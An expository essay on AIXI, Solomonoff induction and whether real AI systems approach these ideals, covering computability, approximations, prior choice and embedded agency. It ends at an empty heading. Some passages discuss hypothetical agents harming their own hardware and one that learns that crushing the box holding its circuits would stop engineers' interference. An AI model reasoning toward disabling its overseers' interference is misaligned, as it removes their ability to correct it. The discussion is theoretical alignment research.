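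Leike and Hutter summarize their results by saying that AIXI is not limit-computable, but their theorems are slightly weaker. For the older definition, they construct a mixture for which even an epsilon-optimal agent isn't limit-computable. For the newer one, they construct a particular environment in which ties prevent the optimal agent from being limit-computable. They don't prove this for AIXI itself, and level 3 is only an upper bound. If some universal mixture never produced a tie, its version of AIXI would be limit-computable.

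### AIXItl, a version that runs

Hutter also designed a computable variant of AIXI, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to expect from it, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

A bad program could claim any value for its actions. Before the first cycle, AIXItl therefore checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proved never to claim more than the value the mixture would assign. Each remaining program's claim is then a lower bound on that value. Hutter proves that AIXItl's claims are always at least as high as those of any program that meets the limits on length and time and has a short enough proof. Because this comparison is based on claims, it doesn't recognize a good program that can't justify its actions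 with them.

Each cycle takes on the order of 2ˡ × t steps, and Hutter calls the factor 2ˡ "unreasonably large". If l is 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, and t is a million steps, this is about 10³⁶ steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need 40 billion years to choose one action, roughly three times the age of the universe. Each additional bit of l doubles the time. The search for proofs is extra, and would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps for proofs of up to 1,000 bits.

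AIXItl is computable, but nobody could run it with limits of any interesting size. Hutter expects its behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow.

### An approach with no known distance

Three claims about AIXI are all true but easy to confuse. First, AIXI exists as a mathematical function. With finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite total discount, there is always a best way to act, and the formula picks it out, with ties broken arbitrarily. Second, no computer can run AIXI, as the copying argument proves. Third, programs can approach its expected reward, in the sense that for any history and any margin, a program's guesses eventually settle on an action whose expected reward is within that margin of the best. In terms of limits, AIXI is the limit system and its expected reward is a limit property.

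Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". The comparison with mechanics roughly holds for the three claims, but the two cases differ in an important way in how the ideal is approached. For the block on a slope, a simple formula gives the error of the frictionless model at any level of friction.

No such formula can exist for Solomonoff induction. Suppose a program's probability for each bit were guaranteed to differ from M's by less than 0.1. Putnam's construction would then generate a sequence in which the program gives each bit a probability of at most 0.5, so M would give each bit less than 0.6. But the sequence is computable, so M's probabilities for its bits must approach 1. The same contradiction arises for any guaranteed error below 0.5.

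For each string of bits, the guess comes within 0.1 and stays there after some amount of computing time. The argument shows that no program can calculate this time, or even an upper limit for it.

The same can happen with actions. Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture that gives a large weight to an environment where the best action depends on whether a program halts. The agent sees the program's code and then chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 0.5 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program eventually halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so an agent within 1/9 of optimal has to choose correctly every time. Its choices would solve the halting problem, so no computable agent is within 1/9 of optimal in every situation for this mixture. An epsilon-optimal agent is still limit-computable, because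 a program that keeps revising its choice will eventually settle on the right one.

An agent that has to act can't keep revising its guess forever, so something has to determine when it stops and uses the current one. If a program makes that decision, the guesser and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a sequence that this predictor never learns. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that such an ideal is really within reach.

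## The case that AIXI is a limit real systems approach

Putnam's argument troubled Ray Solomonoff much less than it troubles Sterkenburg. Solomonoff (2009) proves a version of it himself in *Algorithmic Probability*, but he calls the uncomputability of his method "of a very benign kind" and thinks people can still use the method to make good predictions.

### A gold standard for prediction

Solomonoff argues that forecasters need a way to search for good models, a quick way to compare them, and an estimate of how wrong the chosen ones will be about new data, but never the ideal predictions themselves. They can get the estimate through ordinary testing, by fitting a model to some of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. This measures the error that matters in practice without requiring them to know how far the model is from the ideal.

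Solomonoff induction provides an ideal standard for comparing models. A model's score is the length in bits of its shortest program plus log₂(1/S), where S is the probability the model gives the data. This score is the size to which the model could compress the data, including the model itself, and each extra bit halves the model's weight in the mixture.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 bits are zeros. A fair-coin model with a 20-bit program scores 20 + 1,000 = 1,020. A model that gives zero a 70% chance might need a 30-bit program, but it scores only 30 + 881 = 911 and gets nearly all the weight. If there were only 20 bits, 14 of them zeros, the scores would be 40 and about 47.6. The fair coin would then have almost 200 times the weight of its rival, because the rival's better fit would save too few bits to offset its longer program.

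Someone with limited time should therefore collect models with as much total weight as possible. The total measures their progress but not how far they still have to go. In 1997 Solomonoff described his method as a kind of "gold standard" for systems that learn from data.

He even considers the uncomputability desirable. Any fixed computable method will never learn some patterns, whereas someone who keeps extending the search will eventually find every computable pattern. Both claims are true, but they compare a fixed method with an ongoing search, and at any point in that search the searcher also has only a computable method.

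Arbital's entry on Solomonoff induction calls it a rational ideal for another reason: it does almost as well as any computable rival. If a rival's program is L bits long, the mixture gives any data at least 2⁻ᴸ times the probability that the rival gives it. In terms of compression, the mixture is never more than L bits worse. Against a 1,000-bit program, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions. The bound holds even if nothing computable produced the data.

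The mixture also contains an exact copy of you, so the same bound applies to you. But a program that copied a person would probably be many billions of bits long. Someone who made one yes-or-no prediction every second for 80 years would make about 2.5 billion of them, and could limit their total loss to 2.5 billion bits by always answering "50%". The bound is therefore very useful against simple rivals, but probably useless within a lifetime against a human one.

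### Scaling down from the optimum

Hutter extends the idea of a gold standard from predictors to agents, and compares AIXI to perfect play in chess and perfect solutions of Rubik's cube. A perfect solver never needs more than 20 turns, while people who race to solve it usually take 50 or 60, so a racer who took 60 turns wasted at least 40.

By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI according to the mixture. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) therefore treats universal agents as an upper bound on what general-purpose computable agents can achieve. A designer can then start from AIXI's formula and replace whatever is too hard to compute.

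In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published the most direct attempt to approximate AIXI. Their agent samples possible futures at random, concentrating on the promising ones, instead of examining them all. It also replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over context trees, which are rules for predicting the next bit from the last few. For example, one tree uses only the last bit if that bit was 1, but also uses the bit before it if the last bit was 0. There are 5 trees that look back at most two bits, 458,330 that look back at most five, and about 10¹⁸¹ that look back at most ten. An algorithm averages over all of them with work that grows only in proportion to how far back the trees can look.

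This agent ran on a desktop computer. Without knowing the rules, it learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it received 16 bits of information per turn instead of the whole screen.

Legg was less impressed by the attempts up to 2008. He called the practical methods "a mere shadow" of the theories behind them and noted that mainstream AI had adopted none of them. He thought the theory had so far been useful mainly for studying machine superintelligence mathematically, though he hoped it would someday guide people towards powerful programs.

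In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a broader version of the argument that doesn't start from AIXI's formula. His ideal is a perfect Bayesian agent, which makes the best possible use of its information and which no physical computer could run. He describes AI as "a quest to find shortcuts" to this ideal, in which researchers give up some optimality or generality but keep enough to perform well in the domains they care about. Bostrom thinks this view is useful in practice because a faster method of approximate Bayesian inference can improve computer vision, robotics and genetics at once.

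The history only partly supports this picture. Chris Wallace and David Boulton developed one influential method of choosing the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, and Jorma Rissanen developed another. Both methods look like simplified versions of Solomonoff's, with one best model in place of the whole mixture. But according to Solomonoff, their inventors conceived them independently of his work, although Rissanen had read a related paper by Andrei Kolmogorov. Several people arrived at the same trade-off between simplicity and fit, which suggests that the ideal captures something real about learning, but also that they didn't need the ideal to find that trade-off.

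Cole Wyeth, who has worked on the theory with Hutter, agrees that AIXI is an unrealistic model of reasoning with limited computing power, but defends it as a "limit point" for agents with such limits. Nobody can predict in detail how future systems will save computation, and Wyeth isn't convinced that the specific methods will be essential to understanding the important properties of early superintelligences. Wyeth considers many criticisms of AIXI roughly correct but too informal, and would like theorems that establish exactly where the model fails.

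The argument resembles physicists' explanation of why different fluids behave alike near their critical points, where the details of each fluid also stop mattering. But physicists can calculate how the differences between two fluids shrink at each step of renormalization, and nobody has a similar calculation for the differences between AI systems.

### Chess with unlimited computing power

One defence of AIXI doesn't depend on any real system approaching it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends "unbounded analysis", working out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before trying to solve it on a real computer. He argues that if nobody can write a program that would solve the problem even on an impossibly large machine, people are still confused about what kind of work it involves.

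His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring exhibit that appeared to be a chess-playing machine. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no particular chess move has to follow from the opponent's last one.

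In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a mechanical procedure that would play chess perfectly. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of every possible game. It marks each final position 1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. Working backwards, it then gives each position with White to move the highest mark among the positions that could follow, and each position with Black to move the lowest. Once every possible first move has a mark, White plays the one with the highest.

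The tree of moves is finite if a game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon put the number of possible games at around 10¹²⁰, so a computer that examined a billion billion games per second would need more than 10⁹⁴ years to examine them all. Still, the procedure shows where Poe went wrong. Although the rules of chess don't determine the next move, together with the goal of winning they determine which moves are best.

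Shannon then described a version that could run. It uses the same backward calculation but looks only a few moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions where it stops, for instance by counting a queen as nine pawns, a rook as five, and a bishop or knight as three.

Suppose White's queen can take a pawn. A program that looks one move ahead finds a gain of 1 point and takes the pawn. If it looks two moves ahead, it finds that Black can then capture the queen, for a net loss of 8 points, and it doesn't take the pawn. If it looks three moves ahead, it may find that Black's capture allows checkmate, and it takes the pawn.

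The chosen move can therefore change back and forth as the search deepens, and the estimates disappear only at full depth. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Dana Nau studied artificial games in which searching deeper, but not to the end, makes decisions worse. In chess, deeper search usually helps.

It took 47 years and several new ideas to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. One of these ideas, alpha-beta pruning, is a shortcut in Bostrom's sense. The program abandons a line of play as soon as that line can no longer affect its choice. With 35 legal moves at every turn, there are about 1.5 million positions four moves ahead. In the best case the program has to evaluate only 2,449 of them, and it still chooses a move with the same value as if it had evaluated them all.

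A large enough computer could play perfect chess by searching the whole tree of moves, but no computer of any size can run AIXI. Hutter has suggested that this makes little practical difference, since people have to approximate both. But it does affect what they can check. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, so programmers can count a program's mistakes in those positions. Nobody can produce a comparable list of AIXI's choices for a general mixture.

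AIXI is useful as an aid to thinking even without such a list. It was the first complete description of a general agent with unlimited computing power, and it let people state precisely how such an agent's goals could differ from what its designers wanted. Saying only that an agent should "take the ideally good action" would give them nothing to examine. Arbital compares AIXI to a perfect rolling sphere, arguing that people who can't picture the simple case won't understand the complicated ones.

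Yudkowsky also warns that unlimited computing power can remove what made a problem interesting. He asks how an agent could have good reason to trust a more capable successor that it designs. With enough computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly. But then the agent has to be more powerful than its successor, so the original problem disappears. Frank Knight's perfectly informed economic man had a similar defect, because his perfect information left him no need for intelligence.

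The value of AIXI as a simple case therefore depends on whether coping with limited computing power is a detail of intelligence or a central part of it. In chess, the backward calculation proved a sound basis for programs, and programmers could add efficient search to it. People may be able to build something that works even without such a basis, as they built steam engines for more than a century before Carnot's theory.

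### Guidance from a standard nobody can meet

One might object that telling real agents to reason like AIXI is pointless because they can't. Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) considers the general form of this objection. Ideal epistemology studies what pure rationality requires of a thinker, leaving aside human cognitive limits. Non-ideal epistemology looks for norms that most people can satisfy most of the time. Carr defends ideal epistemology by examining what evaluations of people's beliefs mean and what they are for, and concludes that both kinds of epistemology are useful.

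For example, suppose someone has five seconds to say whether 2,047 is prime. A perfect reasoner would be certain that it isn't, because it equals 23 × 89. For a person without a calculator, "I'm not sure" may be the most sensible answer. Both evaluations are reasonable, since "I'm not sure" takes the person's limits into account and the perfect reasoner's answer is the one that more thinking should lead to.

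Solomonoff's standard can guide people in this way because anyone can compare two written models by their program lengths and the probabilities they give to the data, provided the calculations finish. Neither model has to be close to the ideal. AIXI gives less help with choosing actions, because people generally can't check to which of two actions it would assign the higher value. Either standard could be worth having even if AI systems never came near it.

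### What would make AIXI a benign ideal

The ideal gas is a benign idealization for pressure because the pressure of a real gas approaches what the ideal gas law predicts as the gas gets thinner. To make a similar claim about AIXI, its defenders need a sequence of agents that people could build, a property of those agents that converges to AIXI's along the sequence, and a reason to think that AI development follows that sequence.

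In a 1997 summary in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff describes a candidate for the sequence: "approximations of increasing power", which he calls Resource Bounded Probability and proposes as a general solution to the problem of practical induction. Hutter's AIXItl also forms a sequence as its time and length limits grow, but it is far too slow.

Researchers can run the agent based on context trees and make its trees deeper, but as with the carpeted staircase, adding more steps doesn't bring its predictions closer to Solomonoff's. Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict the binary digits of π, while a context tree, as far as anyone can tell, predicts them no better than coin tosses, however many earlier digits it uses.

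Solomonoff adds that some properties of his approximations are "quite different" from those of the ideal, so anyone defending the limit view must specify which property they expect to converge. Expected reward is the best candidate for AIXI, because computers can eventually settle on epsilon-optimal actions.

The ideal also depends on which universal computer is used to define it. Solomonoff came to see this as an advantage, because people can choose a computer that builds in what they already know. The predictions of the different versions come to agree as data accumulate, but Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that those of their computable approximations don't always do so.

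Even a sequence of systems that converges to the ideal might be unrelated to the systems engineers build. The most promising reason to connect the two is that developers select systems by scores on which the ideal does extremely well. Solomonoff reports that a common prediction method compresses English text to about a third of its size, and that the most refined methods reach a sixth on very large amounts of data. If each character starts as 8 bits, these figures are about 2.7 and 1.3 bits per character. Any method that lowers the figure further comes closer to the ideal on this scale.

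But progress on a scale doesn't mean that systems will reach the end of it. The figure for English could level off well above the ideal's, and a system that predicts English very well may still be unable to predict the digits of π. Bostrom's shortcuts are designed to trade generality for good performance where people want it. Systems that use them could improve every year in the domains their makers care about without getting closer to AIXI in the others.

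## The case that no real system approaches AIXI

Saying that AI systems are getting closer to AIXI requires a standard of closeness. Sterkenburg argues that the usual standard for Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, excludes no computable predictor. Researchers normally make Solomonoff induction computable by limiting the length and running time of the programs in its mixture, and they can recover the original by raising both limits without bound. But the mixture also depends on which universal computer runs the programs, and for any computable predictor, someone can choose a computer on which that predictor is a limited version of the ideal.

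### Choosing the computer afterwards

Laplace's rule estimates the chance of a 1 from the share of 1s so far, so it never learns even the pattern 101010…. We can design a computer on which the one-bit program "0" is Laplace's rule and every other program has to begin with a thousand 1s. This computer is still universal, because it can run any program after the thousand 1s. But if we approximate Solomonoff induction on it by limiting the mixture to programs of at most a thousand bits, only Laplace's rule is left.

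The same trick works for a program that always answers "50%". So any method AI researchers used would count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, and we would learn nothing about the method by calling it one.

If we first fix a computer, such as one based on an ordinary programming language, raising the limits gives a definite sequence of predictors, and Sterkenburg accepts that there is a clear sense in which the later ones are better approximations. But choosing a computer means choosing which patterns to favour. The usual argument for the ideal is that it is universally reliable, meaning that it eventually learns every computable pattern. This is true whichever computer we choose, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Sterkenburg suspects that any argument for one computer over another is really an argument for a particular set of assumptions about the data.

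His second complaint is that every approximation loses universal reliability, since Putnam's construction defeats any computable predictor. This is true, but approximations can have a limited kind of reliability. For example, a predictor can run all programs of at most 20 bits, of which there are about two million, for up to a million steps per bit of output. If it follows the majority of the programs that have been right so far, it will make at most 20 mistakes on any sequence that one of them generates within that step limit, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining. Raising the limits on program length and steps extends this guarantee to more sequences.

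However, this only shows that one family of predictors approaches the ideal. The leading AI systems are neural networks, which don't work through lists of programs. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues reported that small networks with random settings are much more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. They measured simplicity with a common compression method and noted a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that the comparison adds anything. Every predictor favours whatever is short in some way of describing data, so it is more useful to ask which patterns a network favours and where those patterns occur.

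He thinks that "approximate Solomonoff induction", taken as advice to engineers, amounts to "consider as many hypotheses as you can", and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?"

### Predictors that never agree

The choice of computer can make a large difference to early predictions. Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever, so a mixture based on Python predicts another zero. But someone could invent a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a single built-in command, and a mixture based on that language may predict a one.

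Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer that the difference between the ideal mixtures fades over time. Each mixture gives some weight to everything the others consider possible, so by a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, their predictions will almost surely converge. Defenders also say that although the mixtures are uncomputable, people can use computable approximations.

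Neth argues that they can't give both answers. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Two predictors can assign zero to different sequences, and then the theorem doesn't apply to them.

For example, suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss. A second gives half its weight to the coin and half to "every bit is 0". If ten zeros arrive, the second predictor gives the next zero a probability of 99.95%, while the first still gives every future bit a 50% chance of being zero. They disagree even more about whether the zeros will continue forever. The second becomes almost certain that they will, while the first still gives this a probability of zero. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that, in general, if one predictor gives some probability to something that another rules out, it must also give some probability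 to shared evidence driving the two towards total disagreement.

These two predictors are very crude, but by Sterkenburg's argument each approximates Solomonoff induction on a suitable computer. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same computable patterns in advance would make them agree in the long run, but the ideal was supposed to avoid assumptions of this kind.

Neth considers another solution, suggested by an anonymous referee, in which someone adopts the ideal mixture as their real opinion and uses the approximation just to calculate, much as people use 3.14 for π without believing they are equal. Neth grants that this would solve the problem but doubts that it is possible. It seems likely that physical systems can represent and act on only computable probabilities. If so, nothing about a person or machine would make the uncomputable mixture its opinion.

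Neth proves only that agreement isn't guaranteed. Two systems that both give some weight to the pattern in their data will normally both learn it, but then they agree because they share assumptions about the world, not because they approximate the same ideal. This reliance on shared assumptions is a problem for the claim that AI systems are heading towards a single limit, since systems could improve and still end up disagreeing, though it doesn't trouble people who already regard starting probabilities as personal.

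### An AIXI that does nothing

Switching computers causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, but it can be disastrous for an agent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two computers that ruin AIXI's performance.

The first is for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of cycles, say 100, and chooses between two levers in each. The computer reads the first 100 bits of every program as instructions for which cycles to swap the levers in. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so the two levers always look equally good. Every way of behaving is then optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter admit that this computer is unnatural, because all of its programs are longer than the agent's lifetime.

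The second computer makes AIXI dogmatic. The construction works for any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. In that case, it uses an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent does nothing, but never gives reward again once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this punishment "hell". Their new mixture gives this environment about 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture about 1%.

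Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, AIXI expects a reward of 0.02 from doing nothing, and the expected reward for getting to work is 0.9 under the ordinary mixture. AIXI values getting to work at only about 1% of 0.9, or 0.009, so it does nothing. It never learns that the threat is false, because both environments make the same predictions while it does nothing, and so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. AIXI will act only if it comes to expect less than about 0.01 from doing nothing.

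Leike and Hutter then apply this to Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which is the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting more. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same computer, but if they use different ones, its score can be almost as low as any agent's. Any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some version of the test.

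An agent can score close to AIXI while resembling it very little. The same paper proves that, for any fixed version of the test, computable agents can score as close to AIXI as you like, which seems to support the limit view. But the proof uses an agent that copies AIXI's actions for the first few cycles from a stored table and then repeats one action forever. If rewards halve in weight each cycle, a table covering ten cycles gets within a thousandth of AIXI's score, and with two possible percepts per cycle it needs only 1,023 entries. Nobody knows how to fill in the table, and the agent ignores its percepts after the tenth cycle.

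Cole Wyeth finds the dogmatic AIXI less worrying. He regards the choice of computer as a way of giving the agent knowledge, and an agent with good reason to fear an experiment should avoid it. Its trainers could also correct a false belief by showing it a record of what happened when someone disobeyed. This would work here because a single reward after an act of disobedience refutes the threatening environment. Leike and Hutter mention another remedy, making the agent explore more than its own calculation recommends. Both remedies seem reasonable, but they rely on something other than AIXI's formula to make the agent behave well.

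### Following a rule and resembling its results

The blogger nostalgebraist objects to calling successful systems approximations to AIXI, even if they behave like it. Theories of ideal reasoning often start with a set of strategies that real agents could follow. The ideal is then a rule such as "find the best strategy in the set and follow it", or a weighted average over the whole set. This rule does at least about as well as the best strategy because it can draw on all of them, but it is usually not in the set. For example, Solomonoff induction averages over all computable predictors but isn't computable.

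Any system that people build is one program in the set of all programs. It may average over many hypotheses and favour simple ones, but it does so within that one program. AIXI adds only the averaging over all programs, which no real system does.

A very good weather forecaster may make forecasts close to those you would get by consulting every possible forecaster and trusting each according to past success. But she consults nobody, so the rule doesn't explain why her forecasts are good. To explain that, we would have to look at what she knows about the weather.

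nostalgebraist illustrates the point with infinite series for π. Two of them are

π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

π = √12(1 − 1/(3·3) + 1/(5·3²) − 1/(7·3³) + …)

Both come from the same formula in trigonometry, and both add up to exactly π. They do very differently if we stop early:

| Terms used | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0000 | 3.464102 |
| 3 | 3.4667 | 3.156181 |
| 5 | 3.3397 | 3.142605 |
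| 10 | 3.0418 | 3.141591 |
| Value approached | 3.1416 | 3.141593 |

The first series would need about 470,000 terms to match ten terms of the second. The second does so well because each new term is less than a third of the size of the one before. Both are shortened versions of a series for π, so that fact can't explain the difference. Similarly, learning that a system is a cut-down AIXI doesn't tell us whether it will work.

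The standard reply is that minimax, the backward calculation for perfect chess, also can't be carried out in full, yet programs that cut it short play well. Supporters add that the more general a problem is, the more its solution tends to look like some kind of search through possibilities, so an ideal defined by an exhaustive search may be a sensible place to start.

nostalgebraist's answer is that the success of shortened minimax is a fact about chess and about that way of shortening it. This seems right, but it leaves the ideal some practical use, because a programmer who had never thought of minimax wouldn't have had anything to shorten. The agent built from context trees is a similar case, since it follows the ideal rule exactly for a smaller set of strategies. For systems that nobody designed this way, the argument is much stronger. They could come to behave more like AIXI, but we would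 have to explain their success, and predict their failures, from how they actually work.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI's formula treats the agent and its surroundings as two separate machines, connected only by actions and percepts. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller, and he is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

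"Embedded Agency" contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who, like every real agent, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so other things can damage, copy or improve her.

AIXI's hypotheses are environments that programs can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's choices, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. In such a world, AIXI would give the true environment zero weight from the start. It might still predict well, because its mixture of hypotheses does nearly as well as any computable predictor on any data. But *Embedded Agency* points out that the existing proofs about the quality of AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment has nonzero weight, and nobody knows how well AIXI would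 act otherwise.

This problem grows in AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. If each program is limited to 20 bits and a million steps, AIXItl runs about a million programs in each cycle, which takes about a trillion steps, so none of those programs can run a copy of AIXItl. With a limit of 100 bits, AIXItl needs about 10³⁰ times as many steps as it allows each program. Raising the limits brings the agent closer to AIXI but makes it less able to simulate itself.

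*Embedded Agency* accepts that AIXI captures one part of realistic reasoning, which is updating on evidence with a good enough set of hypotheses. It objects that embedded agents also face problems "that are different in kind", such as working out what follows from their own beliefs and deciding whether to trust an improved version of themselves. Better approximations to AIXI don't address these problems. The paper doesn't object to AIXI for being impossible to run, because it accepts models that nobody could run if they help us understand something real.

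### Anvils, heat and exposed code

AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose the best available action in every later cycle. It has no term for the possibility that something will alter or destroy the part of the agent that chooses actions. Critics therefore worry that a robot controlled by something like AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. Under some of AIXI's hypotheses, its outputs stop having any effect once the anvil lands. But the agent needs evidence to favour those hypotheses over others, and the most direct test would destroy the agent.

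Nate Soares, who has worked on the theory of self-modifying agents, has described two games that AIXItl loses for a related reason. In one, a robot can trade $1 of cargo for $100 of cargo if it first commits to the trade. The robot's program is too large for its partner to simulate, so the partner checks the first eight registers of the robot's memory and trades only if they contain a short program that will hand over the $1. AIXItl controls only the register that holds its actions. It can't rewrite the others however long it trains, so it never gets the $100.

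In the second game, the robot's partner decides whether to cooperate by measuring the robot's temperature, without reading any code. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each. The robot can get 3 points by cheating a partner who cooperates, but working out how takes a lot of computing, which gives off heat. If the robot is hot, the partner refuses to cooperate and both get 1 point. AIXItl runs its vast calculation in every cycle whatever it decides to do, so it is always hot and gets 1 point. A trivial program that always cooperates stays cool and gets 2.

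Hutter's proof that AIXItl does at least as well as its rivals doesn't cover these games, because it assumes that an agent affects the world only through its chosen actions. Any physical computer also affects the world by taking up space, using power and giving off heat.

Wyeth considers the game with exposed registers far-fetched. A person negotiating from inside a brain scanner would probably do badly too, since people can't rearrange their own neurons at will. He suggests giving the agent a mental workspace, where an inner AIXI-like program decides what an outer one should think about and watches the results. If the inner program were computable, the whole agent would be too, and it might learn to win. But Soares had already warned that once an agent can change its own code, AIXItl's equations may no longer describe it and the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply.

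On the anvil problem, Wyeth reports Hutter's view that people believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies, and mostly managed fine. Critics reply that people had pain to protect them, and that people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. Wyeth agrees that designers should include something like pain. A robot could receive a lower reward whenever its sensors detected damage, and could learn to avoid damage long before it understood what its body was.

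### Repairs and what they cost

Wyeth has also proposed a change to AIXI. In the original version, if someone tampers with the computer and causes a strange action, AIXI treats the action as its own choice. Wyeth's version works out which actions it would have chosen and ignores the record of what it did. Suppose engineers briefly interfere with its circuits and it sees its arm move in a way it wouldn't have chosen. It can learn that interfering with the box that holds its circuits disrupts its actions, and conclude that crushing the box would disrupt them permanently. Wyeth proves that this agent does as well under such interference as AIXI would if the interference were one of the world's rules.

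The agent still can't represent that the box performs its computations. The agent is also no more computable than AIXI, since even its nearly optimal actions are only limit-computable.

A more thorough repair uses reflective oracles, invented by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that use the oracle itself, which the devices that define the levels of uncomputability don't do. It avoids contradictions by answering at random where any definite answer would be wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players who could predict each other's moves with certainty would face a contradiction, because each would change their move to beat the other's. If they can predict only probabilities, both can settle on playing each move a third of the time.

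With such an oracle, an agent like AIXI can include other agents of its own kind among its hypotheses. But *Embedded Agency* notes that these agents still need unlimited processing power. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, from 2025, shows that programs can approximate a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. This is again limit-computability, so nothing indicates how close the approximation is. There are also many reflective oracles, and Wyeth concedes that none is an obvious choice, so choosing one adds to the arbitrariness already introduced by the choice of computer.

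Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions, using a mixture over possible ways of behaving, rather than assuming that it will always choose perfectly. It then picks the action that looks best given that prediction. This seems closer to how people plan, since someone deciding whether to buy a gym membership should consider whether they will go. But Self-AIXI still predicts its environment with a universal mixture, so no computer can run it.

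One line of work on embedded reasoning does produce a computable method. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market. Perfect consistency would require knowing every consequence of one's beliefs, so the method requires only that no quickly computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A program can meet this standard, although it is far too slow to use.

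nostalgebraist's objection applies here as well, because the program takes much longer to run than the strategies it guards against and so isn't one of them. Logical induction also only supplies probabilities. Someone who wanted to build an agent with it would still have to decide how the agent should choose its actions.

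## Perfect expected-utility maximizers: which exist, and whether coming closer helps

No computer can run AIXI, but perfect expected-utility maximizers already exist for small enough worlds. Such an agent scores each of its options and picks the one with the highest score. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, defines the score of an act a as

EU(a) = Σ_s Cr(s) U(s, a)

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, Cr(s) is how strongly the agent believes in state s, and U(s, a) is how much it values the result of doing a in that state. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance of rain, and you value getting wet at −10 points and carrying an umbrella at −1 point whatever the weather. Carrying it scores −1 and leaving it at home scores 0.3 × (−10) = −3, so a maximizer carries it.

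An agent counts as an expected-utility maximizer if it chooses as though it calculated each option's expected utility and picked the option with the highest, whether or not it does. Four conditions on its preferences guarantee this. Completeness means that for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C if A is likely enough, and keep B if C is likely enough. Independence means that if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

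Its degrees of belief also have to be consistent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance breaks these laws. If she treats her beliefs as fair prices, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays, so she spends $1.20 to get $1. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to an essay by Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing.

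Nothing here requires the beliefs to be true. An agent that is consistently wrong about the weather is still a perfect maximizer.

### A world small enough to get everything right

In noughts and crosses, only 5,478 arrangements of the board can occur in play. Given probabilities for its opponent's moves, a program can find the best move in every position by working backwards from the finished games, much as in Shannon's procedure for chess. A program that assumes a perfect opponent will never lose, while one that assumes random moves may choose differently, perhaps setting a trap that a good player would see. Both are perfect maximizers within the game, and a cheap computer can run either.

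A program can also maximize expected utility perfectly on any fixed, finite list of decisions by memorizing the best answer to each one, as Camara (2021) points out in *Computationally Tractable Choice*. But this method doesn't scale, because someone has to find the answers first and the table of answers can become enormous.

### What goes wrong as the world grows

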